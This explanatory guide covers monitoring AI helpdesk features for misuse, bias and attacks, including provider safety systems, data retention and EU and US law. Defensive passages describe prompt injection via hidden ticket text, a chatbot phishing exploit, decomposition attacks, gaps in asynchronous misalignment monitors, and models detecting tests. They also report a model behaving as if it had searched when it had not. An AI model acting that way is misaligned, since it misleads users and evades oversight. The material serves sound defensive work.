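# Monitoring AI features in a SaaS product for misuse, bias and security risks

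## What is monitoring of a live AI feature, and why is testing before launch not enough?

Monitoring a live AI feature means collecting and examining evidence of how it behaves once real customers use it. Software teams have long monitored their services for crashes and slow pages, and teams that run machine-learning systems also watch for falling accuracy. Language models need broader monitoring because users can type anything, the model can give different answers to the same question, and many products now let it take actions as well as generate text.

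Much of this work falls to companies that sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent and use online. A SaaS company that adds an AI feature rarely trains the model behind it. Instead, it sends text to a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and gets text back. The SaaS company's business customers, called tenants, share one system, but each tenant's data must stay separate.

In an invented example, a helpdesk product has 500 tenants. Its customer-support assistant handles one million conversations a month, reads tickets and documents, and can send emails and issue refunds.

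### The path of one request

Suppose one tenant is an online shoe shop. A customer of the shop, the end user, writes that her boots arrived with a split sole and that she wants her money back. The SaaS company's software puts her message into a longer text that opens with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions normally hidden from the customer. These instructions cover whom the assistant works for, what tone to take and when to offer a refund. Some come from the SaaS company and some from the shop. The software then searches the shop's files, adds what looks relevant, here the returns policy and the order record, and sends the full text to the model provider.

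The model may return a text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as refunding $89 on a given order. The model cannot move money itself. The SaaS company's code receives the request and decides whether to run it. If it does, it issues the refund through the payment system and returns the result to the model, which writes the reply the customer reads. A trace is the ordered record of all this, from the first message through the documents and tool calls to the reply.

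A fault can occur at any point on this path while the rest looks fine. For example, if the refund goes to the wrong order, the customer may still receive a polite message saying her money is on its way, and a team that reads only the messages will miss the error.

### Misuse, attack and bias

Misuse is using the feature to cause harm. For example, an employee of one tenant might have the assistant write and send two hundred emails that pose as a bank's fraud department. The software works as designed, and the victims are outsiders.

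In an attack, someone uses the feature to harm its users or its owner. For example, a stranger submits a ticket containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the model to add another customer's order history to its answer. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

An AI feature can be biased without anyone intending it. Suppose two customers report the same split sole, one in fluent English and the other in the halting English of a recent immigrant. Over thousands of such pairs, the fluent writers get refunds more often. No single trace looks wrong, so the difference appears only when somebody compares the groups.

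Misuse and attack are not always easy to tell apart. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends on customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in rewards for the flaws he found. Many such chatbots will email a customer a transcript of the chat. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address to pass as a genuine customer, then typed a simple instruction into the chat that made the chatbot send someone else what was in effect a phishing email from the company's trusted address. This was an attack because he deceived the company's system, but a criminal using the same method would be robbing a third party. The helpdesk assistant can also send email, so it has the same exposure.

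### The basic measures

A million conversations a month is about 33,000 a day. Reading them all, at one minute each, would take roughly a hundred full-time staff. Most conversations will therefore be checked only by a detector, an automatic tool that flags what looks harmful. A handful of terms describe how well a detector performs.

The base rate is the share of all interactions that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful interactions that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged interactions that are harmful. When the base rate is very low, precision can be poor even for a detector with high recall and a low false-positive rate.

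Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model's behaviour or the outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry works, distinguishes two kinds that need different fixes. In data drift, the inputs change, as when the shoe shop starts selling in Germany and tickets arrive in German. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, if the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that still approves refunds on day 20 is now wrong, even though nobody has changed the model.

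### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an overview of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement, continuous or not, of an AI system and the components that interact directly with it. The post-deployment period begins when the system goes into at least partial operation, so a pilot with five tenants counts. The definition excludes studies of how AI affects the wider economy.

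The team started with 23 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It then expanded the literature review to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks and paper excerpts by theme. The report is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how often problems occur. The literature review also ended in June 2025, before many of today's agents existed.

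The exercise produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply the categories to the helpdesk assistant and are not from NIST.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refunds that follow the tenant's policy |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Response times, failed tool calls |
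| Human factors | Quality and transparency for the people who use it | How often customers ask for a human after a reply |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Hidden instructions in tickets, accounts that send phishing |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether stored conversations respect privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, such as those on human flourishing | Whether some customers lose all access to human help |

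Misuse and attack both fall under security because its definition includes them. Some misuse also falls under compliance, where Rao and colleagues put the weak tracking of terms-of-service violations. The employee who sends phishing emails, for example, has surely broken such terms.

Bias is harder to place because none of the six definitions mentions bias or fairness. The closest match is a workshop attendee's question about how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events, which the paper lists under large-scale impacts. Bias could equally belong under functionality, since the assistant works less well for some customers, or under compliance, since discrimination is often illegal. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap, but a company that assigns each one to a different team could easily end up with nobody responsible for bias. Naveed and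 colleagues list fairness violations among the faults that appear in live systems, but they also found that such matters get much less attention, and have less mature tools, than performance and drift.

Attendees complained about the lack of standards for methods and tools, and one said it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". This is partly because monitoring depends so much on the application; a measure that suits a helpdesk is of little use for a medical scribe. A company that builds on a model cannot see inside it, and the model's developer often does not know what the customer's application does. Vendors release new features faster than teams can work out how to monitor them. Human review does not keep up with a fast rollout, and qualified people are hard to hire. Incentives are also weak, because customers have to want monitoring enough to pay for it. The logs needed for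 oversight can also expose private information.

Other difficulties are specific to particular categories. Logs are scattered across many servers. Pop-up surveys get answers mainly from unhappy people. Drift is hard to detect, and teams seldom have a set of known correct answers to check the system against. The lack of known answers is especially serious for an assistant that issues refunds, because customers may complain about a refund that is too small but have no reason to report one that is too large.

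### Why launch tests fall short

Monitoring matters because even a good test before launch cannot settle how the assistant will behave. If the SaaS company runs 2,000 scripted conversations and a serious fault occurs once in every 10,000, the chance that the test misses it altogether is 0.9999 to the power of 2,000, or about 82%. A month of live use will produce around a hundred cases. The chance of missing the fault is probably higher if the scripts don't resemble what customers write.

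The same test may also give a different result when it is run again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on simulated customer-service tasks involving refunds, bookings and cancellations, running each task five times. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. Outcomes still varied, which they attributed to factors such as arithmetic rounding and server load. They measured outcome consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is its success rate, and averaging the results. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36 and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04.

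On the team's public dashboard, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the most consistent agent scores 0.77 for consistency and has an accuracy of 83.1%. Another agent scores only 0.50 for consistency, though its accuracy is 78.5%. Judged by accuracy alone, the two would seem nearly equal. The most common violation in these tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which happened without any attacker involved. Many models also did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

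Sierra's *τ-knowledge* is a test closer to the helpdesk assistant. An agent must search 698 documents of an imaginary bank, talk to a customer and make the right tool calls. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks on a single try, but only 20.6% on all four tries. Scores have risen since, and the best result on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is now 51.3%. These tasks are deliberately hard and take 9.5 tool calls on average, and a refund for a split sole is much easier. But customers will notice if the assistant handles a request correctly one time and fails the next.

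Testing before launch can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases. GPT-5.1 showed a new behaviour that they call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team also checked how well OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts had predicted whether a given kind of forbidden content would become more or less common after a release. Where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, those tests got the direction right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

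OpenAI's alternative is to take real past conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. On the same comparison, this method was right 92% of the time. The number of categories was small and OpenAI was judging its own method, but the idea is sensible. A SaaS company whose contracts permit it could replay old tickets in the same way before it changes models. It would still have to monitor the new model after launch, because replay can badly underestimate a problem. It put calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. OpenAI mostly attributes the gap to differences between the replay environment and the live one. Tools that depend on outside data, like the helpdesk's order records, are the hardest part to reproduce.

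A test result also goes out of date as the model provider updates the model, the SaaS company edits the system prompt, and tenants rewrite their policies. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within the life of one model than they changed from one model to the next. They caution that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments muddy this comparison, but anyone running a live feature needs to monitor the effects of those adjustments too. OpenRouter routes requests to many hosts, and its *τ²-Bench* continuously reruns an airline-support test on live connections because the score depends on the host as well as the model.

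Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 models could tell test transcripts from real conversations, using 746 in all. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The newest model in each company's family of closed models did best. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of live conversations, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Made-up test data, such as a support ticket from "Jane Test" about "Product A", is probably just as easy to spot.

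Whether models act on this is much less certain. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to tell the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's remarks about being in a test have limited effect on its behaviour. Some developers now compare how often such remarks occur in safety tests and in live traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes such a comparison but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. For a support assistant, ordinary variation between runs seems a bigger worry than a model acting differently because it recognises a test.

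### Monitoring and guardrails

Monitoring detects problems, while a guardrail blocks them during the conversation. For example, code that refuses any refund above $100 is a guardrail, and a weekly count of refunds per account is monitoring. Neither can replace the other. Someone who discovers the limit can request 200 refunds of $99 each, and the guardrail will allow them all, at a cost of $19,800. The weekly count would reveal the scheme, but only after much of the money was gone.

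One component can do both jobs. Suppose a guard model, trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy, scores every email before the assistant sends it. The software holds back an email if its score is very high. If the score is middling, the software sends the email and adds the trace to a queue for a person to read. It stores every score, and over a month the scores show whether suspicious emails are becoming more common and which accounts they come from.

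Rabanser and colleagues leave open where to set the threshold for blocking an action. If it is too low, false alarms erode users' trust, and if it is too high, harmful actions go through. They suggest varying the threshold with the stakes of the task and how easily someone could undo the action. By that reasoning, the assistant's email to a customer, which nobody can recall, should face a stricter check than a draft that an employee will read first.

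What a guardrail blocks is also worth recording. If it blocks forty hidden instructions from one account in an afternoon but doesn't log them, nobody will know to look for a forty-first that got through.

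## Who has to watch for what: the model provider, the SaaS company or its customer?

Three companies are involved in every conversation with the helpdesk assistant, and each holds different evidence. In the case of the refund for the split boots, the model provider sees everything the SaaS company sends it, including the order record and the result of the refund. It can compare this traffic with many other businesses' traffic, so it may spot a new trick for getting round a model's safeguards before any single SaaS company does. But it can't tell whether the order record was correct, or whether the shopper disputed the payment a week later.

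The SaaS company has the whole trace, knows which account sent the message and can compare tenants. But it can't inspect the model, and it can't easily tell a mistake from an odd policy, such as a shop's policy of refunding worn boots out of goodwill.

The shop knows what its policy means, and it hears from its customers when something goes wrong. But it can see only its own conversations, and usually only the parts that the SaaS company's screens display. Contracts and laws divide monitoring among the three parties, and they don't always assign a task to the party that can best see the problem.

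### How OpenAI polices its API

A SaaS company's software calls the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. According to OpenAI's developer guide to safety checks, OpenAI classifies these requests by risk. If the SaaS company's account as a whole repeatedly reaches high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole account's access to the model. The guide still describes GPT-5, although its sample code calls GPT-6.1.

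This is harsh for a company with 500 tenants, because one tenant's employee could make the other 499 lose their assistant. The remedy is the safety identifier, a stable ID for each end user that the SaaS company attaches to its requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. The company should hash the username or email address, which turns it into a string that doesn't reveal the original. A plain hash of an email address is weak protection, since anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches, but mixing in a secret key prevents this. For visitors who haven't logged in, the company can send a session ID.

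With an identifier, OpenAI can act against one person. At its mildest, it holds back the reply while it runs further checks. In a clear violation, it blocks the identifier from its models and currently cannot unblock it. These measures now concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, not refunds. The whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cyber risk, shows the value of identifiers most clearly. If suspicious activity passes a threshold and the company sends no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation. If the company does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. These suspensions last seven days, but a company can ask support to lift one early.

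It can be hard to choose whose ID to send. Suppose an employee clicks a button to summarise a ticket, and the ticket contains a stranger's hidden request for something forbidden. If the SaaS company sends the employee's ID, OpenAI's records will link the attack to its victim. Sending the ticket author's ID would be fairer, but a stranger can write in from a new address every time. OpenAI tells companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but a company can do little to prevent the equivalent in a public support inbox. Whichever ID it sends, the SaaS company should keep both in its own records so that someone can work out who was responsible. Its code must also attach the ID separately in each OpenAI API it uses, because IDs don't carry over between APIs or sessions.

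### Misalignment monitoring

The checks described so far are meant to catch users who want something forbidden, but OpenAI now also checks for agents that do something their users didn't ask for. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automatic system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions where a misunderstanding would be harmful, such as when the agent opens or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop the conversation. A flag is a reason for somebody to review what the agent did, but it doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule.

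Coverage depends first on which model the product uses. According to OpenAI's Help Center article *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the system applies to the Astra models, OpenAI's most capable line. It does not cover a helpdesk assistant that runs on a cheaper model.

It then depends on how the SaaS company's software connects:

| Type of request | Alerts | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
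| Responses API with persisted reasoning, a WebSocket or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes, according to the developer guide | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning into the next request, a WebSocket is a connection that stays open, and compaction shortens a long conversation so that it still fits in the model's context window. All three link successive requests, so OpenAI can recognise the next request as part of a conversation it has stopped. The two OpenAI pages differ on the middle row, because the Help Center article lists only requests that use one of the three mechanisms as monitored. A company that plans to rely on alerts alone should ask OpenAI which description is right.

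When the system blocks a request before the reply begins, the API returns HTTP status 403 with the code misalignment_policy_violation. An error can also arrive partway through a reply, after the user has begun to read it. OpenAI tells developers to send no further actions for that conversation, to keep the request IDs and tool calls, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what they wanted. Code that treats the error as a glitch and restarts the task would skip that review. In ChatGPT a user can sometimes continue a paused conversation, but a conversation stopped in the API cannot resume. A customer waiting for a refund, for example, would have to start again or go to a human.

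OpenAI sends the alerts by webhook, an automatic message from its servers to an address that the SaaS company runs. The company has to set up a webhook for each API project, and doing so does not turn on automatic stopping. The message contains only an alert ID, which the company's software uses to fetch the details. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, these are mainly the model's name, the IDs of the request and response, and one of four categories: potentially unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, or "other". There is no field for the tenant. If the SaaS company hasn't stored request IDs alongside tenant names, it will know that something may have gone wrong for one of 500 customers, but not which one. If the field request_paused is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may still have been running.

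The system works asynchronously, so the agent carries on during the check. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email a customer her order history, and the assistant attaches the order history of every customer of the shop. The email leaves within a second or two. If the monitor flags the error ten seconds later, it can block the next step, but the customer already has the file. OpenAI acknowledges that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions, and it recommends human approval for consequential ones. Only the SaaS company can put a check between the tool call and the email, because its code sends the email.

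Some of the worst cases would also pass this check. If an employee asks the assistant to write two hundred phishing emails and it does, the output matches the request. The check probably wouldn't catch a refund of $98 instead of $89 either. The system might catch a prompt injection, but the guide warns of misses and false alarms and gives no rates for either.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's published advice leaves more to the SaaS company. *API Safeguards Tools* suggests storing an ID for every API call, so that the company can find particular content later, and giving each user an ID. The company can choose to pass the user IDs to Anthropic, but should hash them first. Anthropic also suggests requiring accounts, explaining the permitted uses to customers, and warning, slowing down or suspending people who repeatedly break the rules. For more protection, it offers free real-time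 filters and recommends a human review queue for prompts that a moderation tool marks as harmful.

One of its suggestions, limiting users to a fixed set of prompts or the model to a fixed body of documents, suits a helpdesk particularly well. An assistant that answers only from the shop's own policies is harder to use for writing fake bank emails, and nobody has to monitor for things users can't do.

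Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and does the abuse monitoring itself. It says OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts and responses there, so who monitors a model depends on who sells it. Microsoft describes four stages in its guide to abuse monitoring. First, classifiers score prompts and responses for harmful content. Second, another system looks for patterns across a customer's usage, giving more weight to severe or frequent violations and to signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to break the model's safeguards. Third, a language model reviews a sample of what these stages flag, and an authorised employee may step in when the automatic review's confidence is too low. Finally, if the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

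"Customer" here means the SaaS company. Small violations by several tenants could therefore add up to one suspicious pattern, and the SaaS company would have to identify those tenants before Microsoft took action.

### Zero data retention and who does the policing

By default OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier results. A tenant such as a bank or a clinic may not accept that a company it has no contract with holds its customers' messages for a month. Zero data retention is the usual answer, and OpenAI grants it only to customers it has approved. Its current documentation lists several variants:

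| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses stay | What OpenAI can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's abuse logs, normally for up to 30 days | The logs |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Outside the abuse logs, though some features may store them | Each request as it arrives |
| Zero data retention | As above, and OpenAI also switches off stored responses in its main text APIs | Each request as it arrives |
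| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the SaaS company controls | Patterns across requests, by software only |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Patterns across requests, by software, with human review only where the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | Flagged content, including by human reviewers |

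OpenAI reserves the right to move an approved customer to either of the last two arrangements for particular models, with written notice. A move to Safety Retention must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A SaaS company therefore can't guarantee its tenants permanent zero retention unless it is ready to change models. OpenAI's vector stores, which are searchable indexes of documents, are also not eligible for zero data retention, so a helpdesk that keeps its tenants' files there leaves them with OpenAI until somebody deletes them. If a customer attaches a photo that OpenAI's scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review under every arrangement.

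The drawback of zero retention is that the provider judges each request alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) covers a press briefing where Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. In the helpdesk, an employee might ask on Monday for a polite message about confirming bank details, on Tuesday for a version in the style of a particular bank, and on Wednesday for a list of customers who pay from accounts there. Each request could be innocent, but together they form a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful job into steps that look harmless. Only someone who still has the earlier requests can detect it.

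Under zero retention, monitoring falls to the SaaS company. OpenAI's terms make customers who choose Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. Misalignment alerts for zero-retention requests also have a blank reason field, so an investigator starts with only a category, two IDs and whatever the SaaS company logged. Microsoft exempts customers approved for modified monitoring from storage and human review, but warns that detection may then be less accurate.

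How much a helpdesk company loses under zero retention depends on the harm. No provider offers to check whether refunds follow the shop's policy or whether fluent writers get more of them, so zero retention changes nothing for those problems. But if phishing or hacking is spread over several days, zero retention means the provider can't also watch for it, and the provider knows far more about such attacks than a helpdesk company does.

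In June 2026, Anthropic decided that it needed that history for its strongest models. In a risk report that Axios quotes, it predicted that mandatory retention would be unpopular and might damage its business, but called it essential against attacks that span several requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently lists Fable and Mythos versions 5 to 5.2. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from these models for at least 30 days, even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. An assistant sold to 500 tenants hardly fits that description, though Anthropic says some products built on Claude may extend the option to their own eligible customers under separately agreed terms. Anthropic's other models keep their existing retention settings, so a helpdesk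 that doesn't need a Fable model can avoid this requirement.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both now trying to detect patterns across past requests while keeping customers' data private. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which software searches related requests for patterns and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of data, which can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and sends flags straight to the customer without requiring review by Anthropic's employees.

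*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a commentary from the week of the first announcements, objected that keeping data from a company's employees is different from keeping it from the company's systems, since the scanning software has to decrypt the text to read it. The objection is fair, and a tenant's lawyers may well raise it. A more practical problem for a helpdesk company is that its own staff become the first people to read alerts about cyberattacks and stolen credentials, and it may have nobody trained to judge them. The bank's customers' messages are also still stored, now by the SaaS company instead of the model provider.

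### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses "provider" differently, to mean whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The SaaS company is therefore the provider of the helpdesk assistant, even though another company made the model. The shoe shop, which uses the assistant in its business, is the deployer.

The heaviest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates but not an assistant that answers questions about boots. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. They must use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it operates. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months,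 unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. Employers must inform their workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must also tell people, such as job applicants, when the system helps make decisions about them.

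The provider has matching duties. It must design the system to record events automatically and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 72 also requires it to carry out post-market monitoring, which is the planned and continuous collection of evidence about how the system performs once customers use it. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, and sooner for deaths and some other grave cases. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring feature that discriminates could qualify even if it injures no one.

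These rules do not yet apply to a hiring feature. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, education and credit. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The postponement formally covers the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and contains Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are elsewhere in the Act, but they concern high-risk systems, so in practice they have little effect until the classification rules start. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first start date.

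The high-risk rules will also exempt systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have separate rules. A hiring feature launched in 2026 could therefore stay exempt for years. But SaaS companies change their products constantly, and one that replaces its model every few months could quickly lose the exemption if a new model counts as a significant change.

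Some duties already apply to the helpdesk assistant. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the delay left most transparency rules unchanged. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system. The SaaS company must therefore build the notice in, and it should check that tenants can't remove it when they restyle the chat window. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark their output in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions for assistive editing. For systems already on the market in August, the grace period for marking ended on 2 December 2026.

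Comparing refunds by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data that EU law generally forbids companies to process. The Omnibus adds a new Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must not share the sensitive data with anyone outside the company, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require an ordinary helpdesk to look for bias.

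### American hiring law and *Mobley v. Workday*

The United States has no general AI law of this kind, but New York City regulates hiring tools. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. The employer is responsible for complying, although it often depends on the software company for the data.

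Colorado's 2024 AI act was broader, covering systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It required both the companies that develop such systems and the companies that use them to take reasonable care against discrimination, and to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. Companies using the systems also had to carry out regular impact assessments. The act also required a notice to consumers who interact with an AI system, which would have applied to the helpdesk. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes to the law. Any plan based on the 2024 wording needs to be checked against what the legislature did in 2026.

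Older discrimination law may matter more to software companies than either of these. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, a large SaaS company, and was rejected each time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions and that the discrimination statutes did not cover Workday itself.

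In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the main claims proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had used Workday's tools to do a task they traditionally did themselves, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. By that reasoning, a vendor whose software only sorts applications by a rule the employer sets, as a spreadsheet does, would not be the employer's agent. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither order decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

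These are early rulings by one trial court, and the agent theory comes from employment statutes, so it doesn't apply to refunds. Still, a company whose feature ranks applicants can't assume that a contract leaving all hiring decisions to the customer will protect it from liability. Each employer can check only its own applicants, who are often too few to reveal a pattern of bias. The software company can compare outcomes across all its customers, as far as its contracts allow. If it never does, it may first see the figures when a plaintiff's expert presents them.

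### Where an ordinary helpdesk becomes high-risk

The distance between the two kinds of product is large on paper:

| Duty | Support assistant | Feature that screens applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people in the EU that they are dealing with an AI system | Since August 2026 | Since August 2026, if it talks to applicants |
| EU monitoring, six-month logs and incident reports | No | From December 2027 |
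| Yearly bias audit in New York City | No | Yes, for the employer, if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement |
| Possible liability as an employer's agent in the US | No | Yes, on the reasoning in *Mobley* |

General law on privacy, consumer rights and discrimination applies to both.

A tenant can put an ordinary helpdesk to a high-risk use without telling anyone. For example, the shoe shop's personnel manager might connect it to the shop's recruitment inbox and ask the assistant to pick the ten best applicants. The SaaS company could also create a high-risk use itself by adding a screen that scores support staff on their conversations. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so that screen could make part of the helpdesk high-risk.

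In the first case the shop has changed the system's purpose, so under Article 25 it takes over the provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply. The SaaS company would have to give the shop technical help and information, unless it had clearly specified that the assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system. The Omnibus made failure to give that help a breach that can bring a fine. It is therefore worth banning use of the assistant for hiring in the tenant contract and periodically searching for inboxes where most of the attachments are CVs.

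## What should be logged, and how is customers' data protected?

Suppose a customer of the shoe shop complains that the assistant sent her order history to a stranger. Someone at the SaaS company must find out who made the request, which tenants it affected, what the model read and did, and which versions of the model and its instructions were running. Repeating the conversation won't reliably answer these questions, because the model may behave differently the second time. The investigator depends on the log, the record the software wrote as events happened, and usually can't recover anything the software left out.

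Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend two overlapping sets of log fields. Together they cover the model version, hashes of prompts, the IDs and origins of retrieved documents, tool-call arguments, policy decisions, reasons for refusals, detector scores, human approvals, and unusual patterns in tool calls or tokens. The recommendations come from a literature review, and nobody has tested whether an investigator could solve real incidents with exactly these fields. Neither set includes the tenant or the end user, which a SaaS company needs first, although the survey argues that a system should be able to identify who authorised each action and which untrusted content influenced it.

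### One refund as a log record

Here is what the helpdesk company might store when the assistant refunds $89 for the split boots. All the values are invented.

| Field | Sample value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:22:07 UTC | When did it happen? |
| Trace ID | tr_7f31 | Which other events belong to this conversation? |
| Provider's response ID | resp_c08e | Which of the model provider's records matches? |
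| Tenant | shop_118 | Whose data and money were involved? |
| End user | eu_5d2a, a pseudonym | Who asked? |
| Acting identity | refund-service | Under whose permissions did the software act? |
| Model requested and returned | model-x; model-x-2026-11-18 | Which model replied? |
| Prompt version | support-42 | Which standing instructions applied? |
| Retrieved documents | returns-policy, version 7; order 20418, version 3 | What did the model read? |
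| Tool and arguments | issue_refund; order 20418; $89.00 | What did the model ask the software to do? |
| Permission decision | Allowed by refund-limit, version 3 | Why did the software agree? |
| Approval | Not required under $100 | Did a person agree? |
| Detector scores | Injection 0.03; fraud 0.11 | Did anything look suspicious at the time? |
| Tool result | Success; payment re_9914 | Did the money move? |
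| Text reference | Vault 118, item 7f31 | Where is the conversation, if the company kept it? |

If the shop complains about a $98 refund, the investigator can compare the order record with the arguments the model sent and the result the payment system returned, and find the step where the figure changed.

The log should record each document's version as well as its ID. If the shop shortens its returns period but keeps the same file name, an investigator who opens the file a month later will see a different rule from the one the model used. If a ticket turns out to contain a hidden instruction, investigators can search the log for the ticket's ID to find every conversation in which the model processed it, including those that nobody complained about.

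The log records the end user and the acting identity separately because an agent often works under its own account, and that account alone doesn't show who the agent was working for. GitLab, an online software development platform, does this in its audit log. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the author of an event is normally the agent's service account, and separate fields name the person who started the session.

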